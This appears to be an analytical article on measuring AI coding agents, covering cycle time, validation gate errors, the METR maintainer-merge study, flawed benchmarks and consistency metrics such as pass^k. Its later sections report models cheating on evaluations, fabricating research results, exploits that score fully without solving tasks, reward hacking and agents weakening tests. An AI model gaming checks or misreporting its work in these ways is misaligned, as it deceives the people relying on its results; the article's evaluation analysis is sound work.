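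Work can spend longer in progress and still be delivered sooner. Suppose a request used to wait ten days before a developer started it, then took two days to finish. With an agent, the developer starts it after one day and finishes it eight days later. Time in progress rises from two days to eight, but the customer waits nine days instead of twelve. A team can see this improvement only if it also measures time from the request.

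Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in this dataset on their own initiative. The report therefore describes people who write code with AI tools, including agents they direct, and provides little evidence about systems that take on whole tasks. Faros sells a platform for observing and controlling AI coding, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and that platform is more appealing to customers who believe their AI tools are causing trouble.

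Google's DORA relies on a survey. Its latest annual report, from September 2025, uses nearly 5,000 responses, according to Harvey and DeBellis (2025) in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*. They conclude that AI makes strong teams more efficient and worsens the problems of struggling ones.

More AI use was associated with higher delivery throughput but also with more instability, according to *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026). DORA's throughput score combines several measures, including the time a change takes to reach production. Harvey told TechTarget that the improvement was real but "not a huge improvement". A year earlier, the 2024 survey had instead linked a 25% increase in AI adoption to 1.5% lower throughput, along with 7.2% lower stability, according to *DORA's middle is collapsing* (2026).

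DORA and Faros disagree about whether good engineering practice protects a team. Faros found the same deterioration in organisations that had performed well before AI, and argues that surveys record how developers feel before the consequences show up in production. Faros's own records avoid that problem but come from companies that use its product. Google, which runs DORA, sells AI coding tools.

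The 2025 survey is also a weak guide to agents. The technology journalist Jennifer Riggins recalls in an interview (Coelho, 2026, *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*) that 61% of its respondents had never interacted with one. DORA has announced that it will not run a survey in 2026, according to *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026). Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) builds on the 2025 study and adds a financial model. The model allows for a dip in productivity during early adoption, according to RDEL's *How can engineering leaders calculate the return on their AI investments?* (2026).

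### Two teams that rely heavily on agents

Throughput can rise sharply in organisations where agents write most of the code. Anthropic merged around 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to the company's account in Coelho's interview. Its version control system could not keep up, and the company replaced it with one of its own. Cycle time cannot be calculated from these figures alone, because by Little's law it would have stayed the same if the number of open changes had also grown twelvefold.

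Twill, a company at the other end of the scale, has two engineers. Cate (2026) reports in *Is the software factory working?* that its merged pull requests rose 24-fold between April and September. The share that added features fell from 66% to 16%, so feature pull requests rose only about sixfold. Much of the rest was tests and other safeguards against faulty code. Cate adds that September's features were fewer and bigger than before, which makes even the sixfold figure hard to interpret.

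The median time a pull request stayed open at Twill rose from 1.2 hours in August to 3.5 in September. Cate attributes this partly to congestion in the merge queue and partly to larger, more complex database changes that needed more human review. Same-day emergency releases fell from about ten in August, half of them in the week of a launch, to one in September. Having fewer emergencies may be worth two more hours of waiting for two people who would have to handle every incident themselves.

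### How fast do agents' pull requests merge?

Agents started more than 40% of all pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). The academic studies of how quickly such requests merge mostly use older data. Many draw on AIDev, a large collection of agents' pull requests from 2025.

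*How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) is a study of pull requests that aim to make software run faster. Agents' requests took a median of 0.03 hours, or about two minutes, to merge, compared with 2.65 hours for people's requests. Reviewers accepted 57% of the agents' requests and 65% of the people's.

Across all kinds of work, the difference is much smaller. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests merged sooner, but the effect size was negligible. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), pull requests written by AI alone took about as long to merge on average as those written by people alone. Those that people and AI wrote together merged faster.

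Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of average. If 60 of 100 pull requests merge within two minutes and the other 40 wait five days, the median is at most two minutes and the mean is about two days. Agents' pull requests seem to split this way. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes a study of 33,707 agent pull requests in which about 28% merged almost instantly, while agents often abandoned the rest once a reviewer gave subjective feedback.

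A merge after two minutes usually means that nobody spent long reading the change. *On Autopilot?* found that most pull requests by people and AI together closed without an explicit review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) discusses work by Duma and colleagues, who found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. The developer may have already read the code while working with the agent. If not, these projects saved time by skipping a check.

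Cycle time also varies with the type of change. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) reports that pull requests with tests tend to be larger and take longer, possibly because people get more involved. OpenAI's Codex is an exception, with extremely short times whether or not a request includes tests. A project that compared agents by speed alone could favour one that writes small changes.

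All these times also omit part of the work. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) and *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) both measure from when the pull request is opened. In the shop, that would be 10:00 on Monday, after the agent had written its first version. A person might have spent a day writing the same fix, and none of that day would count. The measurement therefore leaves out the step at which agents are fastest.

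Cycle time is measured per pull request rather than per defect. Suppose a reviewer rejects an agent's first pull request after two days, and a second one merges in two minutes. A study of merged requests would record two minutes, although the customer waited more than two days. Faults that appear after the merge also require another round of work. *Who Finishes the Job?* compares follow-up fixes to merged changes from agents and from people. It reviews earlier work by Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers modify agents' code less often than human code, but that a larger share of those modifications are corrections.

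### What before-and-after figures cannot show

Comparing a team's cycle times before and after it adopts an agent shows how they changed, but not why. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, observes that companies often simplify how they handle requests and bring business experts closer to developers when they introduce AI. These changes would speed up delivery even without AI. Staff cuts or a difficult project could also slow it down, whether or not the team used AI. Faros's comparison has this weakness because a team's quarters of highest AI use usually come later than its quarters of lowest use.

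Comparing AI users with other developers at the same moment creates a different problem, because the two groups may differ for reasons other than AI. According to Osmani, the analytics company GitClear found that daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users, but only about 12% more than they themselves had produced a year earlier. GitClear warned that even part of that gain reflected stronger developers joining the AI group. Most of the fourfold gap therefore already existed a year earlier or has some cause other than AI.

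Shore proposes that each team run a small randomised trial on its ordinary work. People estimate how long a task will take before they learn whether they may use AI for it. The team then compares the ratio of actual to estimated time for tasks with and without AI. If tasks take three times as long as estimated without AI and 1.5 times as long with it, the team is twice as fast with AI. Even far too optimistic estimates don't distort the result, as long as they are equally optimistic for both groups. The two kinds of task alternate over the same weeks, and both use the simplified procedures, so other changes affect them equally.

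If people could choose which tasks to enter, the trial would have the same problem METR had. A company could avoid part of this problem by randomizing every request as it arrives. Developers might still postpone the tasks they have to do by hand, so the company would also need to count the tasks they never finish.

Randomising single tasks can also hide delays that agents add to cycle time, because all the tasks share the same reviewers. Suppose agents double the number of open changes and the wait for review grows from two days to five. Changes written without AI wait in the same queue, so both groups would have similar waits and comparing them would not reveal the three extra days. To detect the delay, a company would have to randomise whole teams with separate reviewers, or alternate longer periods with and without agents. After each switch, it should let the old queue clear before timing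 again.

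## What does a validation pass rate show?

A validation pass rate depends on both the quality of the agent's work and the strictness of the checks. If a team loosens its checks to shorten its cycle time, the pass rate rises even though the agent's work is no better.

A gate errs when it lets bad work through (a *false pass*) or stops good work (a *false failure*). Both terms depend on a standard of good work outside the gate, such as whether a change does what its users need. The invented shop's postage fix, which left foreign orders without postage, was a false pass at both the tests and the review.

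### How a gate's errors change the rate

Suppose 60% of an agent's attempts are good, and the gate passes 95% of good attempts and 40% of bad ones. Out of 100 attempts, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Bad work | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

The pass rate is 73%, although only 60% of the attempts are good. Of the 73 attempts that pass, 57 are good (78%), as are three of the 27 that fail (11%).

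Let $g$ be the share of attempts that are good, $s$ the chance that a good attempt passes, and $f$ the chance that a bad one does. The pass rate is then

$$P = g s + (1 - g) f$$

and the share of passing work that is good is $gs/P$.

Now suppose the pass rate rises to 81%. The agent may have improved, so that about 75% of its attempts are good, in which case 87% of the passing work is good. Or somebody may have deleted a few tests, so that the gate passes 60% of bad attempts instead of 40%, and only 70% of the passing work is good. The team can't tell which happened from the pass rate alone.

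A team that knew both of the gate's error rates could use the pass rate to calculate the share of attempts that are good, with $g = (P - f)/(s - f)$. But the result is sensitive to $f$, the share of bad attempts that the gate passes. If the gate passes 95% of good attempts, a pass rate of 73% means that 60% of attempts are good when $f$ is 40%, but only 51% when $f$ is 50%.

### Retries and successive gates

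The *first-attempt pass rate* is the share of tasks that pass on the first try. The *eventual pass rate* is the share that pass within the number of tries the team allows. If each attempt in the example were independent of the last, 98% of tasks would pass within three tries, and 78% of the passing work would still be good.

But failures tend to cluster on particular tasks. Suppose the agent always does 60% of the tasks well and always does the rest badly because it misinterprets them. Each bad version still has a 40% chance of passing validation, so 78% of the misinterpreted tasks pass within three tries. The retries mostly give bad work more chances to pass, so the eventual pass rate is 91% but only 66% of the passing work is good.

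Retries improve the work when the agent learns from a failure what is wrong, as when the shop's reviewer asked for a missing test. A team that reports an eventual pass rate should therefore also report the first-attempt rate, the number of tries and what the agent learned between them.

The overall pass rate for a series of gates is the product of each gate's pass rate on the work that reaches it. If work must pass five gates and each passes 90% of what it receives, only 59% gets through them all. The tests in the example pass 73% of attempts. Suppose a reviewer sees only the work that passes, and approves 90% of the good work and 20% of the bad. Out of the original 100 attempts, about 51 good ones and three bad ones get through, so 94% of the accepted work is good. The reviewer approves 75% of what arrives, so the overall rate is 73% times 75%, or about 55%. A reviewer who saw every attempt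 would approve only 62%. Multiplying 73% by that figure would give 45%, which is too low because the tests have already removed much of the bad work.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer is as likely to notice faults the tests missed as other faults. If the reviewer misses every bad change that passes the tests, only 76% of the accepted work is good, and the review takes time without removing any bad changes. This is a real risk when one AI model writes the code, the tests and the review.

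### Would maintainers merge what the tests pass?

Coding benchmarks usually rely on automated tests alone to decide whether an agent passes. One of the best known, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks based on resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets an issue's description and the code as it was before the fix. It passes if its change, or patch, satisfies tests it cannot see.

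In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers of these projects would merge the patches that pass. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's tasks and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they would in a real review, and either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without being told which patches came from people. METR concedes that the maintainers may have guessed, since AI-written code has a recognisable style and the projects had already merged the human fixes.

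Maintainers accepted only 68% of these human fixes, although their projects had already merged all of them. So human review also produces false failures, or at least its standard varies between reviewers and over time. METR divides the agents' merge rates by this 68% baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Patches that failed the automated tests count as rejected.

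| Comparison | Automated score minus merge rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All three projects, adjusted | 24.2 |
| All three projects, unadjusted | 34.9 |
| scikit-learn, adjusted | 18.3 |
| Sphinx, adjusted | 23.3 |
| pytest, adjusted | 43.1 |

The first two rows together imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks on average, and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%. Maintainers would therefore accept about 40% of the agents' passing patches, compared with 68% of the human fixes. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even after the adjustment.

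METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the adjustment itself. With only 47 human fixes, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap is real, but instead of 24.2 points it could be anywhere from about 16 to 30.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed:

- The patch did not fix the issue, or its solution had bugs.
- It broke other code in the project.
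- Its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two are faults that tests are meant to catch, so a patch that passes with either one is a false pass. The third shows that maintainers judge patches on more than the tests cover. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't fix the issue. Later Anthropic models improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker.

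METR also counted a patch as successful if a maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, in case maintainers were rejecting nearly finished patches over small matters of taste. About 85% of the human fixes met this lower bar, but the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores.

A model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, also depends on whether tests or maintainers judge success. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when tests decided and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. METR trusts the direction of this difference more than the exact figures because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

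METR's study measures first attempts, and METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would usually revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. Similar feedback might close much of the gap. The maintainers also had no automated checks to run during review, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study covers a single benchmark and harness, and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

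### Results for newer models

METR's results cover five models of different sizes and makers, so they cannot support the claim in a forum post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, that models had not improved at programming for over a year. METR considers its data on the rate of improvement only suggestive. Its finding that merge rates rose more slowly than test scores disappears when the comparison includes only the models that led the field at their release. But the post also points out that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models after Sonnet 4.5.

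The closest substitute comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source maintainers set tasks from their own projects and wrote down what a mergeable solution must do. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge. Other solutions get a weighted score that also reflects qualities such as style. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks.

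Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October with larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. These scores are not merge rates. A solution can clear every blocker and still lose points for style, so the share of solutions that clear every blocker is at least as high as the score. Maintainers did not review each patch, and the benchmark has no human baseline like METR's 68%.

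The new version also shows how much a score depends on the tasks and the gate. On version 1.1, six models scored between 47.0% and 54.6%, so a buyer who used only that version would have thought them nearly interchangeable. On version 2.0, the same six scored between 23.9% and 45.5%, and SWE-2 dropped from third place to last.

Snorkel AI, another company that builds benchmarks, reports similar results on its Senior SWE-bench. Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced solutions that were both correct and in good taste on 34.7% of tasks. These newer results suggest that capable models still often fall short of a maintainer's standard on hard tasks, but they cannot show whether the gap METR found has narrowed.

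### Faulty tests and answer keys

An agent can fail validation because the benchmark's tests or task descriptions are faulty. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. In 59.4% of the tasks, they found faults in the tests or description serious enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable model or person.

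Most of these faults cause false failures. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests required a function with a particular name, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for additional behaviour that the description didn't cover. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

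The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were those that gave o3 trouble. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. METR found a valid patch among the failures on just one of 27 issues, but it did not choose those patches at random. It also looked for valid patches that the tests had actually rejected, whereas OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a valid patch.

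False passes also occur. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) cites earlier work which found that tests for 26 of the 500 tasks accepted wrong patches. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, because the models had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A model that remembers the required function name can pass a task that a better programmer would fail without knowing the name.

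OpenAI therefore recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after reviewing the 731 public tasks in two ways. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

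| Fault | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description does not state | False failures |
| The description leaves out requirements that the tests check | False failures |
| The tests cover too little of the requested feature | False passes |
| The description points towards the wrong behaviour | False failures |

If nobody could pass the broken tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score would be about 70%. The best models scored 80.3%, so they must have passed some tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Weak tests explain part of this, and lucky guesses may explain more. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' histories, which is why the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

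Answer keys can also be wrong outside programming. τ-bench tests agents on simulated customer service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. An agent that handled every customer properly could still have failed almost half of these tasks.

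Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all the tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. Accuracy was significantly higher on the sound tasks, and the agents' stated confidence matched their results better, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. A faulty gate can thus distort seemingly unrelated measures.

Projects also merge fixes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. For 17 of 28 merged fixes with tests, the tests also passed on the original code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked.

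*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of AI agents' pull requests to reorganise existing code. Many of the merged changes introduced new code-quality warnings, often while removing old ones. Some introduced possible security problems without any visible discussion. Not every warning is a real fault, but the merge rate doesn't show that anyone considered the warnings.

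### Passing without doing the work

The examples so far assume that the gate's false pass rate is fixed, which fails if an agent looks for weaknesses in the gate. In the example where the gate passes 40% of bad attempts, suppose a new agent does no better work but gets 90% of its bad attempts through. The pass rate rises from 73% to 93%, while the share of passing work that is good falls from 78% to 61%. Estimates of the gate's accuracy based on the older agent's work no longer apply.

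METR ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

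| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although every row uses the same model and the same runs. Each of the three ways of treating cheating has a problem. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

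METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The usual rule applies only to cheating that METR notices, so undetected cheating would still count as success. The wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate could differ in another harness. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

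METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. OpenAI also acknowledges cases of the model cheating on tasks and making up research results in its own documentation, according to R&D World.

Such gaps can be very large. Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. They also warn about systems that improve themselves by keeping whichever version passes more checks. If the checks have a flaw, this process favors versions that exploit it, a behavior researchers call *reward hacking*.

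The owner of a workflow needs to know whether the agent can read, alter or influence the validation gate. An agent that is allowed to edit the test suite can get a failing change through by weakening a test, perhaps because it has wrongly concluded that the test is out of date. The resulting pass is false whether or not the agent was cheating.

### When an organisation chases a count

People exploit weak measures too. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the popular version of this idea, that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

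The share of code written by AI is a poor target, though a tempting one because it is easy to announce and seems to show progress. Suppose a team produces 10,000 lines of code a month, half of them with AI, and its managers set a goal of 80%. The developers could reach it by having an agent add 15,000 lines of repetitive tests. AI would then have written 20,000 of 25,000 lines, or 80%. Customers would get nothing more, and the team would have 15,000 extra lines to maintain.

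A goal for the share of AI-written code rewards developers for asking an agent to make a change that would take them two minutes by hand, or for keeping a long generated version where a short one would do. They can do either without being dishonest. The figure also depends on whether the company counts lines that an agent suggested, lines that a developer kept, or lines that are still in use a month later.

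Setting a target for the pass rate itself has similar effects. A team can meet it by giving the agent only easy tasks, deleting a strict test, allowing more retries or leaving abandoned attempts out of the total. Requiring a test with every fix is no safer on its own, since many of the tests in *Merged, Not Measured* passed on the unfixed code.

These counts are still useful as descriptions. A company that pays for an AI tool has good reason to ask how much of its code the tool produces. The counts become a problem when they affect budgets or promotions and nobody looks at what they leave out. An organisation can reduce the pressure to game a count by also tracking measures that would get worse if people did, such as review minutes and later faults. It can also let someone who does not benefit from a higher pass rate decide when to change the validation gate.

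### Hidden checks

Hiding checks from an agent makes it harder for the agent to tailor its work to them, but the audits of SWE-bench Verified, which also hid its tests, show how this can go wrong. A hidden check should test only behaviour that the task describes or that a competent person could infer from the surrounding code. It also has to stay hidden from the agent during the task and stay out of the next model's training data. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private for this reason. Version 1.1 also scores runs zero if they consulted a source containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

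The checks also need testing. For each FrontierCode task, the author acts as a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to get a wrong solution past the criteria, which exposes false passes. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the standard one, and if it fails, the criteria are too rigid. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they must fail. This check would have caught the empty tests in *Merged, Not Measured*.

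Lu and colleagues claim an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but describe it in one place as a reduction in false passes and in another as a reduction in all misclassifications. Their procedures are easier to rely on than this figure, and a company can copy them on a small scale by submitting a few known good and known bad changes whenever it alters a gate.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar method to decide which benchmark verdicts they can trust. They run each checker on a correct solution, on an attempt that does nothing, and on an attempt that stops too early. For customer service tasks, they compare the database before and after the conversation and give that comparison priority over what the agent wrote.

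The study also tested checkers written by AI. With one model and the best set-up, their agreement with the trusted verdicts was 0.79 for customer service tasks and 0.47 for Terminal-Bench, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When the AI produced a working checker, most of the checker's errors were failing work that should have passed. AI-written checkers can therefore supplement the other checks in a gate, but they are not yet accurate enough to be used alone.

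### Sampled human review

Experts can estimate how often the gate is wrong by reviewing a random sample of the results instead of all of them. In the example with a 73% pass rate, suppose they review 50 passing attempts and find 39 good. They would estimate that 78% of passing work is good, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 87%. A sample of 200 with the same share of good work would narrow the interval to about 72% to 83%.

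The sample should include failed attempts, which teams are more likely to forget. If experts find that 11% of them are good, the team can estimate the share of all attempts that are good as 0.73 × 0.78 + 0.27 × 0.11, or 60%. It can then tell whether a later change in the pass rate comes from the agent or from the gate.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) shows how to concentrate people's effort on doubtful cases. Two AI models from different companies independently examined 150 runs by computer-use agents and sorted the failures into agent mistakes, checker errors, broken tasks and unclear cases. People then reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and a random sample of 30 on which they agreed. The sample was needed to detect mistakes that both models made.

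*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) used AI models in a similar way on τ-bench's airline tasks. The models read the full transcript of each failed run, along with the airline's policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Because they reviewed only failed runs, they could find runs wrongly marked as failures but not runs wrongly marked as passes.

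AI reviewers cannot yet replace the human sample. The delivery company DoorDash tested its own AI code reviewer on 105 cases, and it caught 53.6% of the problems, weighted by severity. *MathlibPR* (2026) tested AI systems on proposed additions to Mathlib, a library of mathematics in which software checks every proof. None could reliably distinguish contributions that were ready to merge from those that only passed the automatic checks.

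Human reviewers are not a perfect standard either, as the 68% baseline shows. A team could learn how much of the apparent error is ordinary disagreement by giving some items to two reviewers who don't see each other's verdicts. Many projects would first have to introduce human review. Amplifying found no human reviewer for 54.5% of a small sample of 268 agent pull requests merged in established GitHub projects in summer 2026.

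### Tracking later faults

Some faults appear only in use, as the shop's did on Friday. Tracking them means linking every repair, rollback and complaint to the change that caused it, for a fixed period after acceptance. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that benchmarks such as SWE-bench score controlled runs and do not measure how accepted code behaves afterwards. The paper compares agents' pull requests with human ones from the same projects, which avoids mistaking differences between projects for differences between agents and humans.

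A short tracking period makes the work look better than it is. In the example, 16 of the 73 accepted changes are bad. If half of those faults surface within a month, the recorded fault rate at that point will be 11%, when the true rate is 22%. Agents and human authors therefore need the same tracking period, and a recent month's changes are not comparable with those from a year ago.

How researchers define a fault matters just as much. Some studies measure how long agents' code survives before someone changes or deletes it, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that measurement choices determine the conclusion. A team may delete good code when it drops a feature, and faulty code may survive for years because nobody uses it. Counting only changes that repair a fault comes closer to what an owner wants to know, but someone has to classify the changes.

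Faults found later also reveal only false passes. When a gate wrongly rejects a good fix, nobody uses the fix, so no record shows that it would have worked. A team that adds a check after every missed fault will therefore see its false passes fall, but it will not notice how much good work it is rejecting unless it also reviews a sample of rejected fixes.

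## How is robustness measured?

Even if a gate made no errors, its pass rate would not show whether the agent would pass the same task again or under different conditions. *Consistency* is how similar the results are when the agent repeats a task under the same conditions. *Robustness* is how well the agent performs when conditions change, such as when a request is reworded or a tool fails.

An evaluator needs to know an agent's consistency before measuring its robustness. Suppose a repair agent fixes a defect from one report but fails when a support worker words the report differently. The new wording may have caused the failure. But if the agent has a 75% chance of fixing this defect on any run, two runs with identical wording would still give different results 37.5% of the time.

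Ordinary software testing relies on a repeated test giving the same result. Mirto and colleagues point out that this does not hold for agents, because the model's choices and the available tools can vary from run to run. Evaluators therefore have to decide how much variation is acceptable.

### One success in several runs, or success every time

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs of a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ succeed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces pass@k to work by Chen and colleagues in 2021 and pass^k to the paper that introduced τ-bench in 2024. If an agent's runs are independent and each has a chance $p$ of success, then

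$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks, so two hypothetical agents could both succeed on 75% of runs in different ways. The *specialist* always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest. The *generalist* has a 75% chance of solving each task.

| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on a single run | 75% | 75% |
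| pass@4 | 75% | 99.6% |
| pass^4 | 75% | 32% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.25 |

Which agent is better depends on the workflow. Google's Passerine makes several attempts at each bug and filters them before a developer sees one. The generalist would suit such a system if the filters could recognise a good attempt, because nearly every bug would get at least one. A customer service agent usually gets one attempt per customer. The generalist would fail one customer in four, and the company couldn't predict which. The specialist would fail just as often, but always on the same kinds of request, which the company could send to its staff instead.

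The older model GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single runs of τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all of eight runs, was only 25%, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had a 61% chance of success on every task, and 61% if it always solved some tasks and never the others. Real agents, like GPT-4o here, fall between these extremes.

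The last row of the table is a score from Rabanser and colleagues, who are researchers at Princeton University. For $T$ tasks, where $p_t$ is the success rate on task $t$, it is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

A task on which half the runs succeed contributes 0, the lowest value. A task that always succeeds contributes 1, and so does one that always fails, since (2 × 0 − 1)² is also 1. So the specialist gets a perfect score despite failing a quarter of its tasks, and an agent that failed every task would too. The score is designed to measure consistency separately from ability, so it means little without the success rate.

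Agents can also reach the same result in different ways. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, repeated identical requests and compared the agents' tool use. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, the choice and order of tools scored 0.87, but the details passed to those tools scored 0.69. For example, an agent might call a refund tool at the same point in two runs but enter different amounts.

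### Estimating consistency from a few runs

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that evaluators must estimate pass^k for each task and then average the estimates. Raising a benchmark's overall pass rate to the power $k$ instead would give both invented agents a pass^4 of 32%, which is far too low for the specialist.

Raising each task's observed pass rate to the power $k$ is also a mistake, because the result is too high on average. With five runs per task, this method would put the generalist's pass^4 at about 44% instead of 32%. The error comes mostly from lucky streaks. The generalist succeeds in all five runs on about a quarter of tasks, and the method counts each of those tasks as 100%.

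An unbiased estimate uses the number of successes $C$ in $N$ runs:

$$\text{estimated pass}^k = \binom{C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

The estimate for pass^$k$ is the share of groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. If four of five runs succeed, there are five ways to choose four runs, and only one leaves out the failed run. The estimate for pass^4 is therefore 20%, whereas raising the 80% success rate to the fourth power gives 41%.

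Outcome consistency has a similar bias. With five runs per task, the generalist would score 0.40 on average instead of 0.25, and an agent with an even chance on every task would score 0.20 instead of 0. Published scores based on a few runs therefore tend to make agents look more consistent than they are.

Repeating each task more times cannot make up for testing too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate. The correct figure was 7.3 points, because a different set of 20 tasks might have been much easier or harder.

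After additional training on business tasks, a Qwen model's average success on 104 banking support tasks rose from 48% to 62%. But across all five business scenarios, pass@20, the share of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts, hardly changed. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally. The observed pass rate rose on 69 of the banking tasks and fell on 28, though some of these changes were probably due to chance.

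### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge reliability, and derived twelve measures for agents in four groups.

| Dimension | What it concerns | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated runs under the same conditions | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Changed conditions | Accuracy with faults, with changed formats and with reworded instructions |
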